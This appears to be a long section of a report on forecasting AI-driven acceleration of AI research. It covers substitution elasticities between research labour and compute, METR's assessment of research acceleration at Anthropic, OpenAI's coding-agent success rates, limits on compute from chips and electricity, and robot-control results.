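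The model of compute slowdowns by Whitfill and colleagues is the most restrictive. Experiment compute is its only research input, which leads to

Growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of experiment compute

The model forecasts long delays partly because it leaves out AI researchers. The four-year delay for month-long tasks is for AI that completes them half the time. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests, because more of the progress towards it falls in the years of slow growth.

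An appendix adds human labour with σ = 1. If labour and compute have equal weights, and compute growth halves while labour keeps growing at the old rate, algorithmic progress slows by a quarter instead of a half. If labour grew one and a half times as fast as before, algorithmic progress would not slow. AI systems that do research could plausibly supply that much extra labour, so the delays depend heavily on leaving labour out of the model.

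Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into tasks instead. Better AI has two effects in this model. Gains in capability increase the share of tasks that AI can perform, and gains in efficiency increase how much work each chip does on those tasks. As in Davidson's model, the tasks that only people can do set a limit:

Maximum research output = human labour × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

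Here α is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, the value in GATE. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is 5.9 times what people could produce alone. If it can do 90 percent, the limit is 366 times. Complementary tasks therefore don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each effect. The return on efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, and the return on capability is the number of times the limit above doubles. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion. Capability has a return of 3.45, based on the growth of time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Efficiency has a return of only 1.07. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations that allowed for uncertainty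 in the inputs. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations use very inconsistent historical data.

All the compute in this model runs AI researchers, and Tadepalli says the model doesn't cover shortages of experiment compute. The 49 percent figure therefore applies only if experiments don't limit progress. If experiment compute is another input with σ below 1 and its supply is fixed, the acceleration would eventually stop even in simulations where both returns exceed 1, unless better taste kept reducing the number of experiments researchers need.

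| Source | σ | Between | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, first version | 2.58 | Labour and research compute | Company data |
| Whitfill and Wu, second version | About 0 | Labour and frontier-size experiments | Company data with a fixed ratio |
| Forethought | 0.83 to 1 | Labour and compute | Judgment |
| AI Futures Model | 0.87 | Coding labour and experiment compute | Modellers' median estimate |
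| Whitfill and colleagues | None; compute is the only input | | Assumption |
| Tadepalli | 0.61 | One research task and another | Value used in GATE |

### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Cunningham and colleagues take a route that doesn't require a value for σ. They ask whether an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement of at least the same size, with no more hardware or staff. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The acceleration sustains itself if

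return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first quantity from growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing power that go into research, so a 1 percent increase in research effort raises efficiency by about 1 percent. They estimate the third quantity by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or about 0.065 points for each 1 percent increase in compute. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

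That gives a threshold of 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. If a new model scores one point higher and raises research productivity by 15 percent, algorithmic efficiency also rises by about 15 percent, which is enough for roughly one more point. If the productivity gain is smaller, the loop still speeds up research, but each round adds less than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Staff at Anthropic later reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is

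4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9 percent a point. To reach 15 percent, the speed-up would have had to be more than ninefold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Taken literally, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical employees lost all AI assistance but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain over 16 points is 4 percent a point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Total research effort also increases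 by less than the staff's speed-up, because research needs compute too.

All of these corrections would lower the 9 percent figure. But it is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. If the first 12 points had doubled staff productivity and the last four had doubled it again, each of the last four would have raised it by 19 percent.

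The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research inputs triple each year, the threshold is 18 percent at 2.5-fold progress and 7 percent at tenfold, where a gain of 9 percent would already sustain the loop. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. Tadepalli's simulations depend heavily on a closely related number, the growth rate of efficiency. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

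If AI labour becomes abundant relative to the compute available for experiments, each further improvement in AI would speed up research less. A feedback loop that starts above the threshold for accelerating progress could then drop below it. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

Training compute could also end a spurt. Some algorithms work well only at large scale, and an appendix to the paper gives an extreme version:

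Capability = min(A, T) × T

Once algorithmic efficiency (A) exceeds training compute (T), better algorithms add nothing until the company can train larger models. The appendix also suggests a more hopeful explanation for the past pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because their companies were scaling up, in which case they might look for other kinds of improvement if compute stopped growing.

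### What METR saw at Anthropic

Direct observation became possible in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

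METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, shows scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

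Some of the evidence comes from models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. Including the latest internal models makes that conclusion much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

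METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration applies to the current pace. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The conclusion about bottlenecks is the hardest to check. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, and Mowshowitz reports that the redactions include the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Outsiders know that a team with unusual access looked for a shortage and didn't find one, but can't see how close experiment compute was to becoming scarce.

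Other evidence suggests that AI's contribution was large. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has another threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra summarises as progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI rather than extra compute. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

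Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI alone had produced a 1.7-fold speed-up, and this estimate allows a rough test of σ. AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training compute, and Tadepalli attributes only 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software. If the same share applies at Anthropic, algorithmic progress would have had to speed up about 2.5-fold to produce that overall speed-up. The table shows how many times more research labour each speed-up would take, assuming equal weights, experiment compute that stays on its old trend, and progress proportional to research effort.

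| σ | 1.7-fold speed-up | 2.5-fold speed-up | 10-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.87 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 370 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 25 |

If METR's central figures are right, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, near zero, cannot be right for Anthropic in 2026. An elasticity of 0.5 also looks unlikely, though it would fit if experiment compute had a lower weight. The evidence can't distinguish 0.87 from 2.58, because the labour they require differs by less than a factor of two, and estimates of how much AI helps Anthropic's staff vary by more than that. The two values would give clearly different results only at much larger speed-ups. The case against low values is also weaker if Anthropic expanded its experiment compute faster than before, which METR did not rule out.

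### Do these findings contradict the 9 percent estimate?

A company can double its pace of progress without reaching the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues. METR measured how much faster progress has become, while the threshold concerns whether progress would keep accelerating without new hardware or staff. A 2.5-fold rise in research effort over 16 index points is about 6 percent a point, well below 15 percent. By this calculation, METR's result is, if anything, lower than the 9 percent. Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR, so the two studies also come from overlapping groups.

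But METR had later data than the 9 percent figure, which is an average that begins in February 2025 and relies on a survey from April 2026. METR's team saw unreleased models up to the end of October. AI's contribution also seems to have come mostly in 2026. If the whole 2.5-fold rise happened over the last six index points, each point brought a rise of more than 16 percent, and the loop had just passed the threshold. If it happened over the last 12, each brought a rise of 8 percent. The published evidence doesn't show how quickly the rise happened.

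Anthropic's hardware was growing throughout, so nobody has observed the loop with fixed hardware. METR's finding shows that AI can already speed up AI research substantially, but it doesn't show whether the loop is already self-sustaining or needs more chips every year to keep going.

### Uneven research skills at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides evidence from a second company on how often coding agents finish research tasks by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, which is higher than the March rate for the shorter tasks.

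Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. The low rate is some evidence against Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that AI would be especially helpful in making models run efficiently, although building a serving system is different from tuning one that already works.

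If research tasks are complements, excellent monitoring cannot make up for poor serving code. People still have to do the work that agents can't, and their time limits the whole project. This bottleneck is separate from experiment compute, and the rising success rates suggest that it is easing, but they may make agents look more capable than they are. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

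OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. So experiments kept up with the extra labour, but The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's available compute had grown too, which makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

AI systems that do research also compete with experiments for chips. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of OpenAI's research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

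How companies divide their chips between agents and experiments could eventually show whether σ is above or below 1. As AI researchers become more productive, a company does best to move chips from agents to experiments if σ is below 1, because experiments are becoming the scarcer input, and from experiments to agents if σ is above 1. The 100-fold increase isn't yet enough to tell which is true, because agents had only just become useful and their use started from almost nothing.

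Cunningham and colleagues suggest faster ways to find out. A company could give its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress, although this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change, because the answers would be nearly the same whether σ is high or low. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would distinguish high values from low ones much better.

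## Will electricity, chips and construction allow compute to keep growing?

Compute-centric forecasts rely on growth in compute, which in turn depends on chip production, data centre construction and electricity supply. If any of these falls behind, compute drops below its trend, and so does the number of experiments that companies can run with it.

### From money to working chips

Building data centres takes money, and so far there has been plenty. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a special report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), put the largest technology companies' capital spending at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise another 75 percent in 2026. These companies can no longer pay for data centres alone, so they also have to raise money from investors and lenders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks construction from satellite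 images and permits, cites a case study of Anthropic in which financing looked unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Chip factories, called fabs, etch circuits onto silicon wafers. Other plants package each finished chip with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip busy. The chips then go into a data centre, which draws its power through large electrical transformers that change the voltage.

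Most of the lead times below come from a 2025 essay by Epoch AI. The exceptions are grid connections, from Mills's *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns* (2026); gas turbines, from Horton's *AI is going to run out of power* (2026); and transformers, from Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026).

| Step | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
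| Renting chips that are already running | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | 6 months |
| Adding machines to an existing fab | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | 4 to 5 years |
| Building a very large data centre | 1 to 3 years |
| Building a large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Getting a large transformer | 2.5 years |
| Getting a large gas turbine | More than 5 years |
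| Connecting a new power plant to the US grid | 5 years |

Lead times vary for packaging and memory. The chipmaker TSMC roughly doubled its advanced packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to add 60 percent a year through 2026. Memory makers have had more trouble keeping up, and Spencer and Singh expect the current shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

Many of these steps can happen at the same time, so the slowest one determines when a data centre can open, and that is rarely constructing the building. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. A developer who orders a turbine only after construction starts could have a finished building without electricity for years. Some companies therefore order early. According to Global Data Center Hub, Chevron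 ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

### The largest training run that each limit allows

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, is a worked example of how to check a compute forecast. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At fourfold growth a year, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030. The study estimates the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by then, and takes the smallest estimate as the limit.

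| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency is the time a signal needs to pass through the layers of a model and between chips. Training has to process one batch of data after another, so even unlimited chips could not finish an extremely large run within nine months. These sequential steps limit the speedup, as in Amdahl's law, but training runs are still far from that limit.

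The calculation for electricity starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts altogether. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times as large. By 2030, however, Epoch AI expected chips to be 4 times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to save another factor of 2, and training runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

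Power needed ≈ 27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts

A gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes. The study projected that the capacity of all US data centres would grow from about 40 to 90 gigawatts. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. One company might own a third of that and devote 80 percent of its share, about 8 gigawatts, to a single training run.

Supply therefore exceeds need, but not by a safe margin. The 30 gigawatts is the difference between two larger numbers, so it shrinks sharply if data-centre capacity grows more slowly than the central estimate of 15 percent a year. At 10 percent, only about 11 gigawatts would remain for AI, and 3 gigawatts would be available for the largest run.

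A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must be about 100 million. The study's median projection for chips was well above this, so electricity was the tighter limit. The study concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible, and that the trend could continue to 2030.

The study takes the tightest limit, which amounts to using the fixed-proportions formula, but it allows a little substitution by assuming that companies short of power or chips would train for longer.

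### How the 2024 estimates compare with 2026

Two years later, most of the quantities in the study are on or ahead of schedule. The largest training run that Epoch AI has identified, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training runs had grown fourfold a year from 2024, they would have reached that size in the spring of 2026, but Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Companies disclose little about their training runs, so larger ones may have followed.

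The study projected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had already reached about 1.1 gigawatts by the spring of 2026. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, a site will reach 5 gigawatts in early 2028.

Chips are also ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts deliveries by late 2025 at the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will pass 100 million around the end of 2027. The 2024 study projected that the number of chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and the speed of each by 44 percent, which together give 1.9- to 2.9-fold annual growth. The actual rate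 of about 2.5-fold is in the upper half of that range.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, has held up too. It projected that the world's AI compute would grow about tenfold by December 2027, or a little over twofold a year, and that the leading company's would grow 40-fold.

The world's compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold. The difference has to come from longer runs or from a few companies using a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they have room to expand. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the total 2.5-fold, their share rises 1.6-fold a year and would go from a quarter of the total to all of it in about three years. If their compute grows threefold a year, it would take between seven and eight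 years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the whole buildout would have to accelerate for scaling to continue. AI companies and their suppliers already invest almost $1 trillion a year, so accelerating the buildout would require dramatic economic changes.

### Larger projects take longer

The essay on lead times gives another reason to expect a slowdown. GATE, the economic model discussed earlier, implies that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Real investors don't know whether that much would pay off, so they expand in steps and check the returns before each new one. Each step is larger than the last and takes longer to build. A company that needs $30 million worth of chips can rent them, while one that needs $300 billion worth may have to wait for new fabs. The essay's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's stock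 of compute adds about a year to the lead time.

They apply this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar stock around 2030, but with lengthening lead times the date becomes 2035. Simple arithmetic gives the same five-year delay. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.2-fold step is about a third of a tenfold one, so each step takes roughly four months longer than the one before. After five steps the extra time is

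4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20 = 60 months

The result is sensitive to this guess. Epoch AI acknowledges that a tenfold increase might add only four months, and the same calculation would then give a delay of about 20 months. Companies might also apply for permits before they have funding, or find ways to judge an AI system's value before customers use it.

The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. One reason may be that a fast-growing company can avoid the lead time by taking over data centres that others started years earlier. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, for example. But this works only while there is capacity to take over, so the argument could still prove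 right later in the decade, when a few companies use most of the world's compute and can grow only as fast as someone builds more.

### Demand for AI output

Serving customers takes chips that could otherwise be used for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world could generate if all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 percent of total AI computing power, ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model.

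The model first reads the request, which is mostly a matter of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, so the speed of the memory matters most. Chips can do the arithmetic for one group of requests while they fetch data for another. The time for a group is therefore approximately

Time = max(total arithmetic time, total memory time)

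The researchers adjusted this formula to match 111 tests on real machines. For requests of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second. For requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common when an AI agent works through a large body of code, they could produce only 500 million a second. Capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and so has an estimate for all providers. The researchers also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as engineers at Apple or Meta do, demand would be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so capacity for the longest requests might already be too small. If demand was 4 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 and kept growing tenfold a year, it would overtake the capacity for short requests by mid-2027.

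The tenfold growth counts tokens that companies delivered, so it doesn't mean that most customers went without. Companies probably delivered so many by using smaller or more efficient models. Better chips and software also help. Epoch AI found that capacity for agents' requests grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold. A shortage would therefore mostly raise the price of the largest models, and Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times.

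A shortage could either slow or speed up the growth of training compute. High prices give companies a reason to use chips to serve customers instead of training models, but they also bring in revenue to buy more chips.

### How much electricity will AI need and get?

American AI data centres had a capacity of about 5 gigawatts in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its study with the Electric Power Research Institute found that capacity could plausibly exceed 50 gigawatts by 2030. The largest single training run would use 4 to 16 gigawatts. Horton points out that another tenfold increase, to 500 gigawatts by 2035, would take more electricity than all American customers buy today.

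The 50-gigawatt figure comes largely from trends in chip production and investment. The study did not model in detail what might prevent companies from getting that much power, so the figure is better read as an estimate of how much electricity AI companies will want. Using it to forecast how much they will have assumes that the power supply will keep pace.

The IEA considers supply as well and expects slower growth. Spencer and Singh project that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that use by AI-focused data centres will triple. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate of 50 percent. They consider faster growth before 2030 less likely than they did a year earlier, because of bottlenecks in energy equipment and chips. They think investment in removing those bottlenecks could speed up growth after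 2030.

In October 2026, Mills reported that Goldman Sachs expects data centres' demand for power to rise by 170 percent between 2025 and 2030, with more than 60 percent of the growth in the United States. A Goldman executive called power "probably the forever bottleneck". Power plants and storage projects totalling 2,600 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection, more than twice the country's current capacity, though developers may never build many of them. Since January, developers had cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects, 76 of them after local opposition.

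Computing can grow faster than electricity use because the leading AI chips do about 40 percent more computing per unit of energy each year. With that improvement, the IEA's forecast of 25 percent annual growth in electricity would support 1.75-fold annual growth in computing, and the forecast of growth from 5 to 50 gigawatts would support 2.2-fold. Both are below the recent 2.5-fold growth, and far below the fourfold growth that many forecasts assume for the largest training runs.

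News of delays can make the shortage look worse than it is, because companies plan far more than they need. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that Goldman expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned data-centre capacity to come online. Horton cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of campuses planned for 2026 was under construction. Yet Epoch AI estimates that AI computing worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026. If the United States has half of that, as the study with the Electric Power Research Institute assumes, it already has at least 10 gigawatts, which is slightly ahead of a steady path from 5 to 50 gigawatts.

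### Ways around the grid

Developers who cannot wait five years for the grid can generate power on site, usually from natural gas. The plant isn't very expensive compared with the chips. By the 2024 study's figures, a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, and the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. A data centre with its own plant also needs spare generators, and Spencer and Singh estimate that it has to build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses. Even with 70 percent more capacity, the plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt used, or 9 percent as much as the chips.

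Gas turbines are hard to get, and orders for them rose by 70 percent in 2025. Spencer and Singh doubt that on-site gas will be faster than the grid for large numbers of data centres. They expect it to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building. Portable turbines are easier to get, and Colossus has used dozens of them, but they are noisy and pollute the air, which adds to local opposition. New York state suspended new data centres in July 2026.

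Solar panels with batteries avoid the wait for turbines. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, accepts that they could power 100-megawatt sites but argues that gigawatt sites need custom high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive. An industry survey cited by Global Data Center Hub gives a shorter average wait of 128 to 144 weeks. Small sites could still help a great deal. About a third of AI's power goes to serving customers, which companies can do from many places, and the 2024 study found that companies could also spread a training run across the country.

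Manufacturers could build more transformers, but they remember how the last boom ended. American utilities added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then demand for new plants disappeared. The Swiss company ABB closed transformer factories and cut a tenth of the jobs in that business. Manufacturers that doubt AI's growth will expand cautiously, and having fewer transformers will make that growth harder.

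Data centres that can reduce their electricity use in peak hours need less new grid equipment, because grids have spare capacity for most of the year and run short in only a few hours. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* recommends offering faster connections to data centres that agree to these reductions. A data centre that shut down completely for 100 hours a year would lose only about 1 percent of its computing, and batteries could cover part of that loss. Spencer and Singh expect data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

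Companies can also build abroad. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates is due to have the equivalent of 2 million H100s by January 2028, almost twice as many as the largest site of 2026. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, and that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Spencer and Singh also note that armed groups or states have targeted data centres in conflict zones, which could affect decisions to build in the Gulf.

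New nuclear plants will come too late to help much this decade. By the end of 2025, data-centre companies had agreements for 45 gigawatts from small modular reactors, but the IEA expects the first of them to start operating only around 2030.

Efficiency is the least visible way to ease the limits on grid power. The energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to Spencer and Singh. But new uses, such as making videos or running agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Forecasters also have to avoid counting efficiency gains twice, because the projections above already include improvements in chips.

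### What a two-year delay does to a forecast

Suppose a forecast assumes that the compute in the largest training run grows fourfold a year. Part of that growth needs no extra power. If chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year and training runs 15 percent longer, both in line with Epoch AI's projections, then power has to supply the rest:

4 = 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.15

Now suppose that power stops growing for two years and then resumes its old rate. Over those two years, compute grows 2.6-fold instead of 16-fold, which leaves it short by a factor of about 6.2. The date of any later milestone moves by

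Delay = ln(6.2) / ln(4) = 1.3 years

A two-year delay in power thus sets the forecast back about 16 months. If the forecast uses effective compute and methods keep improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the delay is nine months. If the developer instead ends up with half the compute it planned and growth then continues as before, the delay measured in physical compute is six months.

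A lasting change in the growth rate affects the forecast more. American capacity would have to grow 58 percent a year to go from 5 to 50 gigawatts in five years. If the power available for the largest run grew only that fast, compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take more than seven years instead of five.

The calculation leaves out several things that would make the delay longer. A shortage of power would reduce the number of experiments, so methods would probably improve more slowly and nine months is likely too low. Without extra power, a company would have to pay to replace its old chips to benefit from better ones. Chips or memory could run short at the same time.

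Other omissions make the calculated delay too long. Companies could move power from serving customers to training, or catch up quickly after the delay by installing chips they had already bought. The calculation also treats the industry as one developer, although delays differ from site to site. A forecast of when AI first reaches some capability depends mostly on the leading companies, which can outbid others for available power.

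## Do robots and laboratory work keep pace with better AI?

More chips and electricity let AI do more work, but fitting a new part to a boiler still takes a person or a robot. Predicting when AI will be able to do every desk job is therefore not enough to predict when it will be able to do every job.

Forecasts about desk work often become forecasts about all work without anyone deciding to make that claim. For example, a forecaster may estimate when AI will be able to do any job that a person could do remotely. Someone then repeats this as the date of AGI, which many readers understand as AI that can do any job. An economist calculates how much output would rise if machines did all the work, and a journalist combines the date with that number, although nobody has estimated when there will be enough robots. A model can also include this assumption. In GATE, AI takes over manual work once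 effective compute is high enough.

Some people make the leap deliberately. AI that does all desk work would include excellent robotics engineers, they argue, so good robots should soon follow. That may be right about design, but the date has a second part:

Date of physical automation = date when AI controls robots well enough + time to build enough robots

Good control takes software and data about physical action, and the software improved very quickly in 2026.

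### Control software

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots made by Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers for the line. A second model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96 percent.

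The 96 percent success rate is hard to judge. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the task or the pace of the line. If the rate is for a single bracket, and a container needs 20 brackets, the robot fills about 44 percent of containers without a mistake. If it is for whole containers, the robot is much closer to being useful. The trial covered two plants but only one job, so it also does not show how the robots would do with other parts, after months of wear, or when nobody is nearby to correct a mistake.

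In laboratory tests, robots do some tasks much better than others. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model raised the success rate for closing a toolbox lid from 0 to 93 percent, but reached only 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot using the previous model could unscrew a light bulb 92 percent of the time but screw one in only 36 percent of the time.

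General-purpose language models can now control robots by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2, the runner-up, in 43.

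Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. In 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

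Simulators only approximate how cloth folds, how water splashes and how a plate slips in the hand, so a score, good or bad, might not carry over to a real kitchen. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control real two-armed robots, and it unfolded T-shirts, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF's robots don't have to walk or balance, which may be part of the reason. The company ran 16 tasks 30 times each, and the average success rate was 41.2 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. With 480 runs, luck is very unlikely to explain that much improvement.

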